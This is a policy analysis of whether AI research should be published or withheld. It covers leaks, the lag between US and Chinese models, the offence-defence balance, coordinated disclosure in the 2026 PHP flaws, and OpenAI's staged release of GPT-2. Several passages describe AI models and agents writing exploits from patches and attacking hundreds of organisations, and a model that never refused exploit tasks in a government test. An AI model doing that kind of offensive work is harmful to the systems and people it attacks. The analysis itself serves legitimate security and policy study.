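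DeepSeek shows how expensive the other ingredients can be. Public reports suggest that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones while using about a tenth as much computing power. Even so, analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million, which makes the achievement look within reach of a modest group, is for V3's final training run and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, excludes earlier research and experiments.

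Large companies also get very uneven results from their own knowledge. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient at turning computing power into test performance as those at the 10th, with release date and developer held constant. Some of that spread reflects models built for special purposes rather than differences in skill, but it still suggests that having a method does not guarantee a good result.

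AI models may now supply some of the skill that an adversary lacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests how well models can turn a known software flaw into an attack. Each model receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and the patch for the flaw. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the available goals, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In a separate test on ten such tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused.

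A published description of a software flaw may help less skilled people more than it did a few years ago. This does not apply directly to biological or chemical weapons, where an attacker also needs materials and practical laboratory skill.

### Leaks through staff, theft and copying

Adversaries may learn what is in a paper even if the laboratory withholds it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which an adversary could obtain an AI laboratory's methods, drawing partly on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. The experts worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or social events. They also thought that even an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or a careless former employee. These are judgements about what is feasible, and they do not show how often laboratories lose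 secrets.

An idea can be much easier to steal than a model. Workshop participants said that an overheard phone call could give away a concept as important as the transformer's attention mechanism. The study considers defenses against the most capable states, such as isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A laboratory might need government help to adopt these measures, which would probably change its researchers' daily work.

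People can also legally take knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law does not cover employees' general knowledge, skill and experience. It cites research finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds, and argues that high staff turnover moves knowledge quickly between organisations and countries. The percentage shows how international the field is, but not how many researchers later worked in China or what knowledge they took with them.

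Adversaries can also use distillation, which Toner (2026) described in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee as one of many kinds of misuse that AI companies try to detect and prevent, with mixed success. Stricter controls would stop more of it but also make the products harder for honest customers to use. Even successful distillation does not necessarily reveal how the original laboratory trained its model.

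All these leaks reduce how much a later publication helps an adversary, but only if that adversary received the leaked material. A foreign intelligence service that steals a method has good reason to keep it to itself, so the same method could still be new to criminals, terrorists and less capable states if somebody published it a year later.

### Small groups and rival states

A paper about training very large models offers a small group almost nothing, because the group cannot pay for the training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out cheap techniques that improve a model after its main training, or while it is running, because small teams and even individuals could apply them to models whose weights are already public. A narrow technique of this kind may therefore help a small group more than a far more important discovery about training.

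Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reproduce older abilities. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could pass a low threshold on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A model had already passed that threshold by January 2023. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to train the smallest such model fell 50-fold over the period studied. The researchers warn that this drop lowers costs for malicious users too, though not necessarily for access to the most advanced abilities.

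A rival state with engineers and processors can use almost any paper, but it can also discover more for itself, so publication probably just saves it time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued and a state received every new method six months late, it would need about 1.7 times as much computing power to keep up (2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7). Withholding one ordinary paper would cause only a small part of that increase.

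Published methods that save computing power are more useful to a state that cannot easily buy more processors. A government that relies on restricting chip exports to that state therefore has a stronger reason to worry about papers that describe such methods. A single result can also matter more than average if it corrects a rival's mistake, as Fermi's graphite measurements might have done had they been published.

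Unlike China or the United States, some states have competent engineers but no leading laboratory. They may be able to use important discoveries that they could not make themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by what the most capable adversary could do without it, since many other adversaries have less talent and computing power.

### The spread of ideas between the United States and China

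Several studies estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds an average lag of seven months since 2023. Its later comparison of open-weight and closed models is also relevant, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI (2026) used its own tests, some of them unpublished, to evaluate the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model.

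| Comparison | Date | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight behind closed models, Epoch AI | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests chosen by DeepSeek | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests by CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, on tests by CAISI | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |

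The result depends on the choice of tests, and CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to DeepSeek's general ability. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly, and developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen.

Assessments of Kimi K3 differed in a similar way. In July 2026 the model tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a public ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But a joint British and American government evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found it significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

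On these figures, secrecy has not delayed Chinese laboratories by much more than a year in matching an American model's general ability. The lag might have been longer if American laboratories, which were publishing some methods and withholding others, had published less. It also reflects differences in chips, data and money, and a laboratory can catch up by inventing a different method. *Background for understanding the diffusion* defines diffusion as acquiring something that already exists, such as an algorithm or a trained model. Comparing finished models cannot show whether a laboratory caught up through diffusion or independent discovery.

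The study by Mertens and colleagues comes closer to measuring the spread of methods. It separates a model's MMLU-Pro score into the effects of computing power, release period and developer, plus a remainder. Ten times more computing power raised the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Release in the last period instead of the first, roughly two years later, raised it by 0.69 with computing power and developer held constant. This shared progress therefore had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5).

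That estimate is fragile, because applying the same formula to the results for the major developers' 122 models gives only about a 2.2-fold gain, and the statistical uncertainty is large enough that the true gain could be zero. Shared progress also includes anything that improved models across the field, whether it spread through papers or staff moves or arose independently in several places, so the study cannot show how much publication contributed.

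Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. They also find large differences in efficiency between developers, and infer that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues instead that AI companies have little "secret sauce" because open-weight models are close behind despite less computing power and worse data. The two views are easier to reconcile at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues find that proprietary methods matter less than they do for small models. But their study left out reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since late 2024, so neither source shows how long a leading laboratory's current methods stay secret.

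Ideas also travel from China to the United States. Chinese laboratories have released the weights of leading models and published technical reports about them. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, puts China's share of top AI publications at 41%. An American restriction would not affect that work, and American researchers would presumably keep using it. But the 41% figure covers published work as a whole, and a restriction could still matter in a narrow field where American laboratories were well ahead.

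Few studies follow individual methods from discovery to use by a rival. Such a study would need to record when each laboratory first used a method and whether it learned the method from a paper, a former employee, a stolen document or its own experiments. Laboratories have little reason to disclose that history, especially if it involves theft. Current evidence supports a general estimate of months for leading Chinese laboratories, but not an estimate of how much time any particular paper would save them.

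### Openness as a national strength

Many opponents of restriction argue that publishing strengthens a country even if its rivals read the papers. Domestic companies and universities can benefit from a published method immediately, and the country with the most computing power may be best able to use it. The finding that computing power explains most frontier performance supports this argument for the United States, as long as it keeps its advantage in chips. But a method that saves computing power may help a rival with fewer chips more than it helps the leader.

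Openness can also attract talent, since researchers build their reputations on published work and may prefer a country where they can publish. A large share of top researchers studied in China as undergraduates, so the United States could lose a lot of talent if secrecy made them feel unwelcome. But that share is not evidence of how many would leave, or refuse to come, because of a rule that covered only a few papers. Strict vetting and travel limits might deter them more than occasionally withholding a result.

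Another benefit is scrutiny by outsiders. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that openness lets the public see some of what laboratories are working on, which helps hold them to account. Castro calls open research and responsible disclosure essential to secure encryption. If a government or company hides a mistaken result, fewer people can find the error, and the country may waste money or rely on a weak system.

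A country gains influence over what others build next when they adopt its models and tools. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that developers in the United States and China have kept using leading open language models, including Chinese ones. Scientists in American- and Chinese-dominated institutions also used them in broadly similar ways, apparently choosing models more for usefulness and availability than for national origin. Open release can therefore win users in a rival country. It is harder to establish whether those users give China political or military leverage, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them without the developer's permission.

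The main reply is that a country can have most of these benefits without publishing every result. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, for example, won worldwide attention for R1 while keeping part of its method private. Redwood Research notes that developers of open-weight models still keep some things secret, such as the mixture of data they train on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods to protect, but accept that some may deserve protection while others could be public.

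Supporters of openness can answer that nobody knows in advance which results to withhold. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper mainly about machine translation, and a security reviewer at the time would have had little reason to stop it. This is a serious objection to any attempt to withhold general advances, but a weaker one to withholding a working attack on a named system, because the attack's danger is clear from the start.

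The reply also works better for some benefits than for others. A country could withhold a few dangerous papers each year and probably still attract researchers and win users for its models. But it would lose outside scrutiny of those papers unless it gave independent experts private access.

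## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

A publication that gives an adversary something new may still make people safer, because defenders can read it too. The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from international relations, where scholars use it to compare how easy it is to attack and to defend. Shevlane and Dafoe applied it to pieces of knowledge and set out the factors that affect whether sharing them helps attackers or defenders more.

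Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and every other benefit of openness, so showing that a publication helps attackers more than defenders is not enough to justify withholding it.

### What each side gains

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would soon have learned its contents anyway or cannot use them. A criminal who finds a flaw independently can pass it on to many others who could not have found it themselves.

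Shevlane and Dafoe warn against using a single paper to judge whether attackers could apply the research, since later work may supply what is missing. When OpenAI withheld part of GPT-2, one objection was that the model's text was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation, but other researchers soon began to solve that problem.

Publication can give defenders a technical insight that helps them build a protection, or a warning about a danger they had overlooked. A warning is most valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders cannot guess which one matters. It adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse.

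The insight and the warning reduce harm only if somebody works on a defence and an effective one is possible. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works, and some attacks overwhelm any defence. The defence also has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing its code once, whereas other defences require millions of people to act separately. The fields that Shevlane and Dafoe compare differ widely in how feasible an effective defence is and how easily it reaches people.

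| Published knowledge | Possible defence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often within weeks | Few obstacles, since many programs update automatically |
| How to make a new virus | A vaccine or treatment | Some viruses resist vaccines, as HIV does |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replacing the master-key system | Somebody must change the locks in every building |
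| How to enrich uranium | Almost none | A centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker |

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a secret flaw can cause 100 units of harm and attackers have a 10% chance of finding it themselves. Withholding the flaw then leads to an expected harm of 10 units. Publishing it tells every attacker, so the harm is whatever defenders fail to prevent.

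| Invented case | Attackers' own chance of finding the flaw | Harm that defenders remove after publication | Cost of withholding | Cost of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good fix | 10% | 95% | 10 | 5 |
| Poor fix | 10% | 20% | 10 | 80 |
| Poor fix, break-even | 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 |

Publishing is better when the share of the harm that defenders cannot remove is smaller than the chance that attackers would find the flaw on their own. If that chance is 10%, defenders must remove more than 90% of the harm. If defenders can remove only 20%, publishing is better only when the attackers' chance is above 80%. A larger total harm does not change which choice is better, but it makes the wrong choice more harmful.

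The example assumes that attackers exploit every flaw they learn about and that defenders can do nothing about flaws they have not heard of. If many attackers ignored the flaw, publishing would do less harm than the table shows.

### Why computer security came to favour disclosure

Software flaws usually fit the first row of the table. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully fixes the flaw, and that automatic updates distribute it easily. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whom they cite, contrasts open-source programmers, who learn from outsiders who find their mistakes, with an army, which would learn very little by publishing the location of its land mines.

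Coordinated disclosure improves on immediate publication by giving defenders a head start. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a patch takes a month to write. If the discoverer publishes at once, attackers strike before the patch is ready and defenders prevent only 60% of the harm, leaving 40 units out of 100. If the discoverer tells only the software's maintainers, attackers may have a 2% chance of learning about the flaw during that month. If they don't learn of it, the patch prevents 95% of the harm, so the expected harm is 6.9 units (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 5). That is also less than the 10 units expected from keeping the flaw secret forever, but the advantage disappears if the secret is likely to leak.

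AI researchers borrowed these ideas and drew opposite conclusions. OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. A University of Washington team used other arguments from computer security to justify publishing Grover, a model designed to write fake news. The team reasoned that malicious users could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who replicated GPT-2, objected that OpenAI had delayed for several months, while security researchers often wait only about a month.

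### Why the lesson may carry over only weakly to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that arguments borrowed from computer security fit AI research. AI systems imitate human activities such as speaking and writing, so people who misuse them often exploit social habits, which are much harder to change than code.

They give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. The fraud worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, a useful habit that no software patch can remove.

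A new paper on voice cloning would give such criminals a better method. Defenders would mainly gain a warning, and further warnings help less once the first frauds have made the news. A company can partly protect itself by calling the executive back on a known number before it pays. But every company has to adopt that rule separately, and a frightened relative may not think to call back. Nobody has measured how much harm these calls prevent, but as a defense they look closer to the poor fix in the worked example than to the good one.

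Automatic detection has drawbacks as a substitute for a patch. To detect cloned voices, a telephone company might have to monitor private calls, pay for a lot of computation and interrupt honest callers with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's developers discarded the generated articles that their own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the developers retrained the detector on many such articles. This is a reason to share a detector only with trusted defenders.

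Some defenders may not need the publication. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, so a company such as Facebook may be more likely than an attacker to discover a relevant insight on its own. Publishing the insight would then add little to the company's defences.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than with computer security research. They call their analysis preliminary, and they base it on reasoning about types of misuse rather than a count of actual harms. It applies less well to research on getting around the safeguards of a model that runs on its developer's machines, because the developer can change the model for every customer at once, much like patching a website. Developers cannot do this for weights that people have already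 downloaded.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI research can also uncover ordinary software flaws, which can be patched. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), an account by the security company Wiz, reports that at least one of them affected every PHP version of the past decade.

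The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a PHP developer noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it at the time. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which had used an OpenAI model, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and Wiz followed on 24 August. PHP's maintainers then prepared the patches in private. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Wiz and others helped prepare protections before the flaws became public.

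The arrangement held for about ten weeks and broke down two days before the planned release. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online on 20 October and PHP brought the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack. On the morning of the release, the software distributor Chainguard put out patched files more than six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to compare them with the old files and look for the flaw.

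Someone may have known about the flaws even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an apparent attempt to exploit them on 17 October. The attempt hit one of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers. Popular AI adds that Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned about the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Either the secret had leaked from the people preparing the patch or an outsider had found the flaws independently, and both possibilities count against a longer delay.

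After the patches were released, attackers tried many times to exploit the flaws, with limited visible success. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts between 21 and 28 October. Only two succeeded against the company's deliberately vulnerable servers, both from a single address on 28 October. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers also used the flaws against real targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

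By 3 December, security specialists were debating whether they had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) raises in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The attack counts cannot settle it, because the flaws may have been hard to exploit in practice, or defenders may have acted in time. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the cyber agencies of the European Union and Britain had advised organisations to take systems offline, and hundreds of websites became unavailable.

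The case also shows that even software patches work less well than the theory assumes. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) lists seven critical problems, including an incomplete fix for the October flaws that PHP had to repair in November.

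If the unpatched half of those systems accounted for half of the possible harm, the expected harm from publishing would be 50 in the worked example. Withholding would then be better unless attackers had more than a 50% chance of finding the flaw themselves. That chance was probably high by August 2026, since three teams reported the same problem within two weeks and Calif had used only generally available models. But all three teams were unusually skilled, and Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. The unpatched systems may also account for less than half of the possible harm, because well-run organisations with more to lose tend to update first.

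### Less time between disclosure and attack

Coordinated disclosure requires a flaw to stay secret long enough for defenders to finish a patch and install it. AI is shortening the time they have for both. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw when given only a rough idea of what it was about. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the same developer said that such fast discovery appears incompatible with how open-source projects keep new flaws secret. If a rumour is enough for AI to find a flaw, each additional person who knows about it before disclosure increases the risk that attackers will find it too.

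The patch can also reveal the flaw. In CAISI's tests, AI models turned a browser patch into working attacks. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's article, quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, as writing that AI makes such conversions cheaper. A reviewer who delayed a technical paper after the patch was released would therefore gain little time, because capable attackers could work from the patch.

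Ezra and Zhang also describe an attack that GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August 2026, one person directed several hundred AI agents at a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim in under four hours. GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so the attacker did not need access to a leading laboratory's best system.

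Rapid updates do not always prevent attacks. In July 2026 the website software WordPress automatically forced its fix for two flaws onto affected sites, but Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* records confirmed attacks within days. Searchlight Cyber, the company that found one of the flaws, says attacks began less than two days after the patch. Neither source shows how many sites the forced update protected, so the attacks are not evidence that it failed.

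These cases may not be typical. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that attackers had used only 1% of the flaws AI had helped find. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck said that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. The low percentage is reassuring about the average flaw but less informative about the most serious ones. It also predates the attacks on the print-management program and PHP. By the end of September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

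Publishing can still be better than secrecy when AI speeds up attacks, because the same tools help attackers find unpublished flaws. Suppose AI raises the chance that attackers find the flaw themselves in the worked example from 10% to 40%, and cuts the share of harm that defenders can remove from 95% to 70%. The expected harm is now 40 from withholding and 30 from publishing, so publishing is still better, although both choices are much worse than before. If defenders could remove only 50% of the harm, withholding would be better.

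### Defenders left out and mistakes left hidden

One objection to withholding is that nobody knows who all the defenders are. Someone who finds a flaw can notify the program's maintainers and a few large companies, but will miss others who might have protected themselves or found a better fix. Searchlight Cyber says its customers knew about the WordPress flaw more than two days before the public, while other defenders started at the same time as the attackers.

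Notifying more people is an imperfect solution because any of them may reveal the secret. Chainguard, for example, received the PHP patch in advance so that its customers could update promptly, but released it early. A government reviewer would face the same choice about how many people to notify of an AI paper, and would also have to guess who might use it to build a defence. The reviewer would tend to undercount these defenders, because a reviewer can consult only the people who come to mind.

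Secrecy can also hide mistakes and delay repairs. After PHP's developers noticed the problem in 2024, their security team considered several fixes, could not agree on one, and repeatedly stopped and restarted the work. The PHP Foundation later called the delay a "structural failure". Fixing the flaw became the top priority only after outsiders demonstrated an attack. Publishing the early signs might have brought help and pressure sooner, but it might also have led attackers to a flaw that had no fix.

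Publication does not guarantee a quick repair either. Another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that an update was still on its way. During those weeks, attackers could read about the flaw while users waited for an official fix.

The case for outside scrutiny is strongest when people rely on a system because they believe it is secure, which is why the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for testing encryption in the open. The case is much weaker for research such as a method of enriching uranium, because additional readers would probably help correct the method without finding a defence against nuclear weapons.

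## How AI researchers and companies have limited publication themselves

Researchers and companies have often withheld AI work without any government requiring it. The best-documented case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 and released in full almost nine months later. Supporters and critics of restraint drew conflicting lessons from it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

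OpenAI withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the three larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and GPT-2 could continue an opening line with several mostly coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, online impersonation and mass-produced abuse or spam. OpenAI did publish a technical paper and the smallest version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the size of the full model.

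OpenAI published the paper on the first day, so the case is much stronger evidence about withholding weights and tools than about withholding ideas.

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release" and said the gaps between versions would give people time to study the models and their effects. The table gives each version's size in parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights.

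| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million parameters, plus sample text from all four versions | The Grover team published its training code and smaller models, and gave the largest to researchers who asked |
| June | | A student in Munich announced a copy of the largest GPT-2, then decided not to release it |
| August | 774 million parameters | Two students at Brown University released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters |
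| September | | Salesforce released CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, and the Grover team released its largest model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion parameters | |

OpenAI had other motives besides fear of misuse. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who had used the model to write fake news about Brexit and was alarmed by how good it was. The same employee also called the decision "a symbolic thing." OpenAI staff expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted the field to practise restraint before those models arrived. They also wanted to act before Google. In January 2019, Google researchers had named writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a similar design, and OpenAI staff assumed that Google would release its work in the usual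 way.

### Looking for misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI watched for harm between releases of GPT-2. Staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse the model, but no clear cases of sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. These people showed little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by mid-May. OpenAI attributed that interest to press coverage of its own announcement, which had warned about misuse.

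Four outside groups studied the unreleased versions under a legal agreement or through a restricted interface. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it, OpenAI became more willing to release it. By November the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

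That finding could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that the delay gave people time to prepare. Serious misuse could also have gone undetected. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that they could not observe sophisticated criminals or states well, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The observation period was also short, since the public had been able to download a model of comparable size for only about ten weeks when OpenAI published its finding.

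### How outsiders copied it

OpenAI knew from the start that others could rebuild GPT-2. In August 2019 it disclosed that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. None had publicly released a full-sized copy, and OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible" two days before the Brown students released theirs.

The case of Connor Leahy, the student in Munich, shows how informal this coordination was. He had spent about 200 hours on his copy and planned to publish it, partly because OpenAI's secrecy made the project more exciting. OpenAI's head of policy called him to explain the possible harms, which shook his confidence but did not change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then argued to him that GPT-2 itself would do little damage, but that the field needed a habit of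 caution before it built something worse. Leahy did not want to be the person who broke that habit, so he decided not to publish. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

Nobody had a similar conversation with the Brown students, who had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply. According to Shevlane, the students had originally wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own copy because they could not get access to it. The Grover team also complained about access, because OpenAI had offered it only limited use of a smaller version. By restricting researchers' access, OpenAI gave some of them a reason to build the model it was withholding.

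Google also made copying easier, through a cloud computing programme that gave free processing time to Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team. Leahy valued his share at about $43,000. The Brown students used $500,000 worth but considered most of it wasted, and one of them thought a patient person could have trained a copy for less than $10,000. That student told Shevlane that Google gained because widely read projects showed off its processors, and that the programme's staff had asked the students to release their model quietly.

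Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face held back its larger models, and so did the Israeli company AI21, although AI21 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk. Shevlane calls OpenAI's staged release a partial success, estimating that it delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. He says companies cooperated more than universities because a company can review its employees' papers and refuse to release their models, whereas a university department has little power to stop a researcher from publishing.

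### What each side took GPT-2 to prove

Academics' first reaction was mostly hostile. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get press coverage. Packt Hub collected several critical tweets. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl wrote that secrecy inflated the work's importance while preventing anyone from replicating it. Others resented that journalists had tried the model before scientists could.

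These critics thought later events proved them right, because students had copied the model within months, no wave of machine-written propaganda had appeared, and researchers had lost time they could have spent on defences. The Salesforce team went further and argued that scientists cannot be expected to restrain themselves. Shevlane points out that this reasoning is circular when a laboratory uses it to justify its own release.

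Supporters judged the experiment by its influence on other researchers. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. OpenAI's policy staff counted it as an achievement that other laboratories had begun to discuss the question and, in some cases, to delay release. An executive from a large laboratory attended the Partnership on AI's March 2019 dinner on publication norms and left keen to consider adding a check for malicious uses to the company's internal review.

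Both sides can be right because the critics judged how well OpenAI contained one model, while the supporters judged whether it changed publishing habits. GPT-2 is fairly good evidence that voluntary delay fails when the method is public and copying the model costs only tens of thousands of dollars. It provides little evidence about more expensive models or unpublished methods, which companies turned to next.

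### From releasing models to selling access

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, very differently. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI delayed the paper by some months and, according to the senior employee, made it "a really big, dull paper" to avoid attracting attention. The paper appeared in May 2020. In June, OpenAI began offering customers access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), and it never released the weights.

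An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the API followed up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". Under staged release, OpenAI had to guess how people would misuse a model before releasing it irreversibly. With the API, the company could vet developers in advance and respond to misuse as it appeared. Researchers could also study the model without receiving a copy that might leak.

This control lasted because GPT-3 was expensive to copy. Leahy had by then helped to found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to release an open equivalent so that safety researchers could study it. Google's free processing time was no longer enough, and a global chip shortage delayed the hardware that another company had promised. In February 2022, two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, EleutherAI's largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. The lack of processors had delayed the group for longer than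 any norm had delayed the copying of GPT-2. Leahy's change of position also shows how fragile a norm can be, since he chose restraint in 2019 but was soon working to release a much stronger model.

The API also had a commercial purpose. It began in early 2020 as an internal research tool, and staff then realised they could sell it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and the senior employee acknowledged "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Shevlane observes that the two aims support each other, because a company must control access to a model both to charge for it and to block misuse. The aims can also conflict, as when customers' demonstrations made GPT-3 famous within weeks of the API's launch, although OpenAI's researchers had tried to avoid drawing attention to it.

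A company that controls access to its model also chooses who may examine it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for reporting something unflattering.

### Ethics review at conferences

Academic conferences tried to use peer review to encourage restraint. In 2018 Brent Hecht and others proposed that reviewers expect authors to discuss the harms of their work as well as the benefits. NeurIPS adopted the idea for its 2020 conference, after critics objected to several papers at the 2019 meeting, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. Authors had to write a statement on broader impact, and specialist reviewers examined papers that raised ethical concerns.

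The new system stopped very few papers. In 2020, the conference sent 13 papers to ethics review and rejected four of them on ethical grounds. It accepted about 1,900 papers that year. In 2021, it recruited 105 ethics reviewers and accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds and nearly 7,000 for academic reasons.

The low numbers are weak evidence that few papers were dangerous, because the reviewers were mostly not looking for danger. The 2021 organisers described their aim as educational, and an author could usually satisfy them by rewriting a passage. One paper presented a method for identifying chess players by their style of play, which others might adapt to identify people from their writing. Its authors added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting for studying the risk, and the conference accepted the paper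 with its method unchanged. The GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI had delayed because it feared speeding up the field, won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2020.

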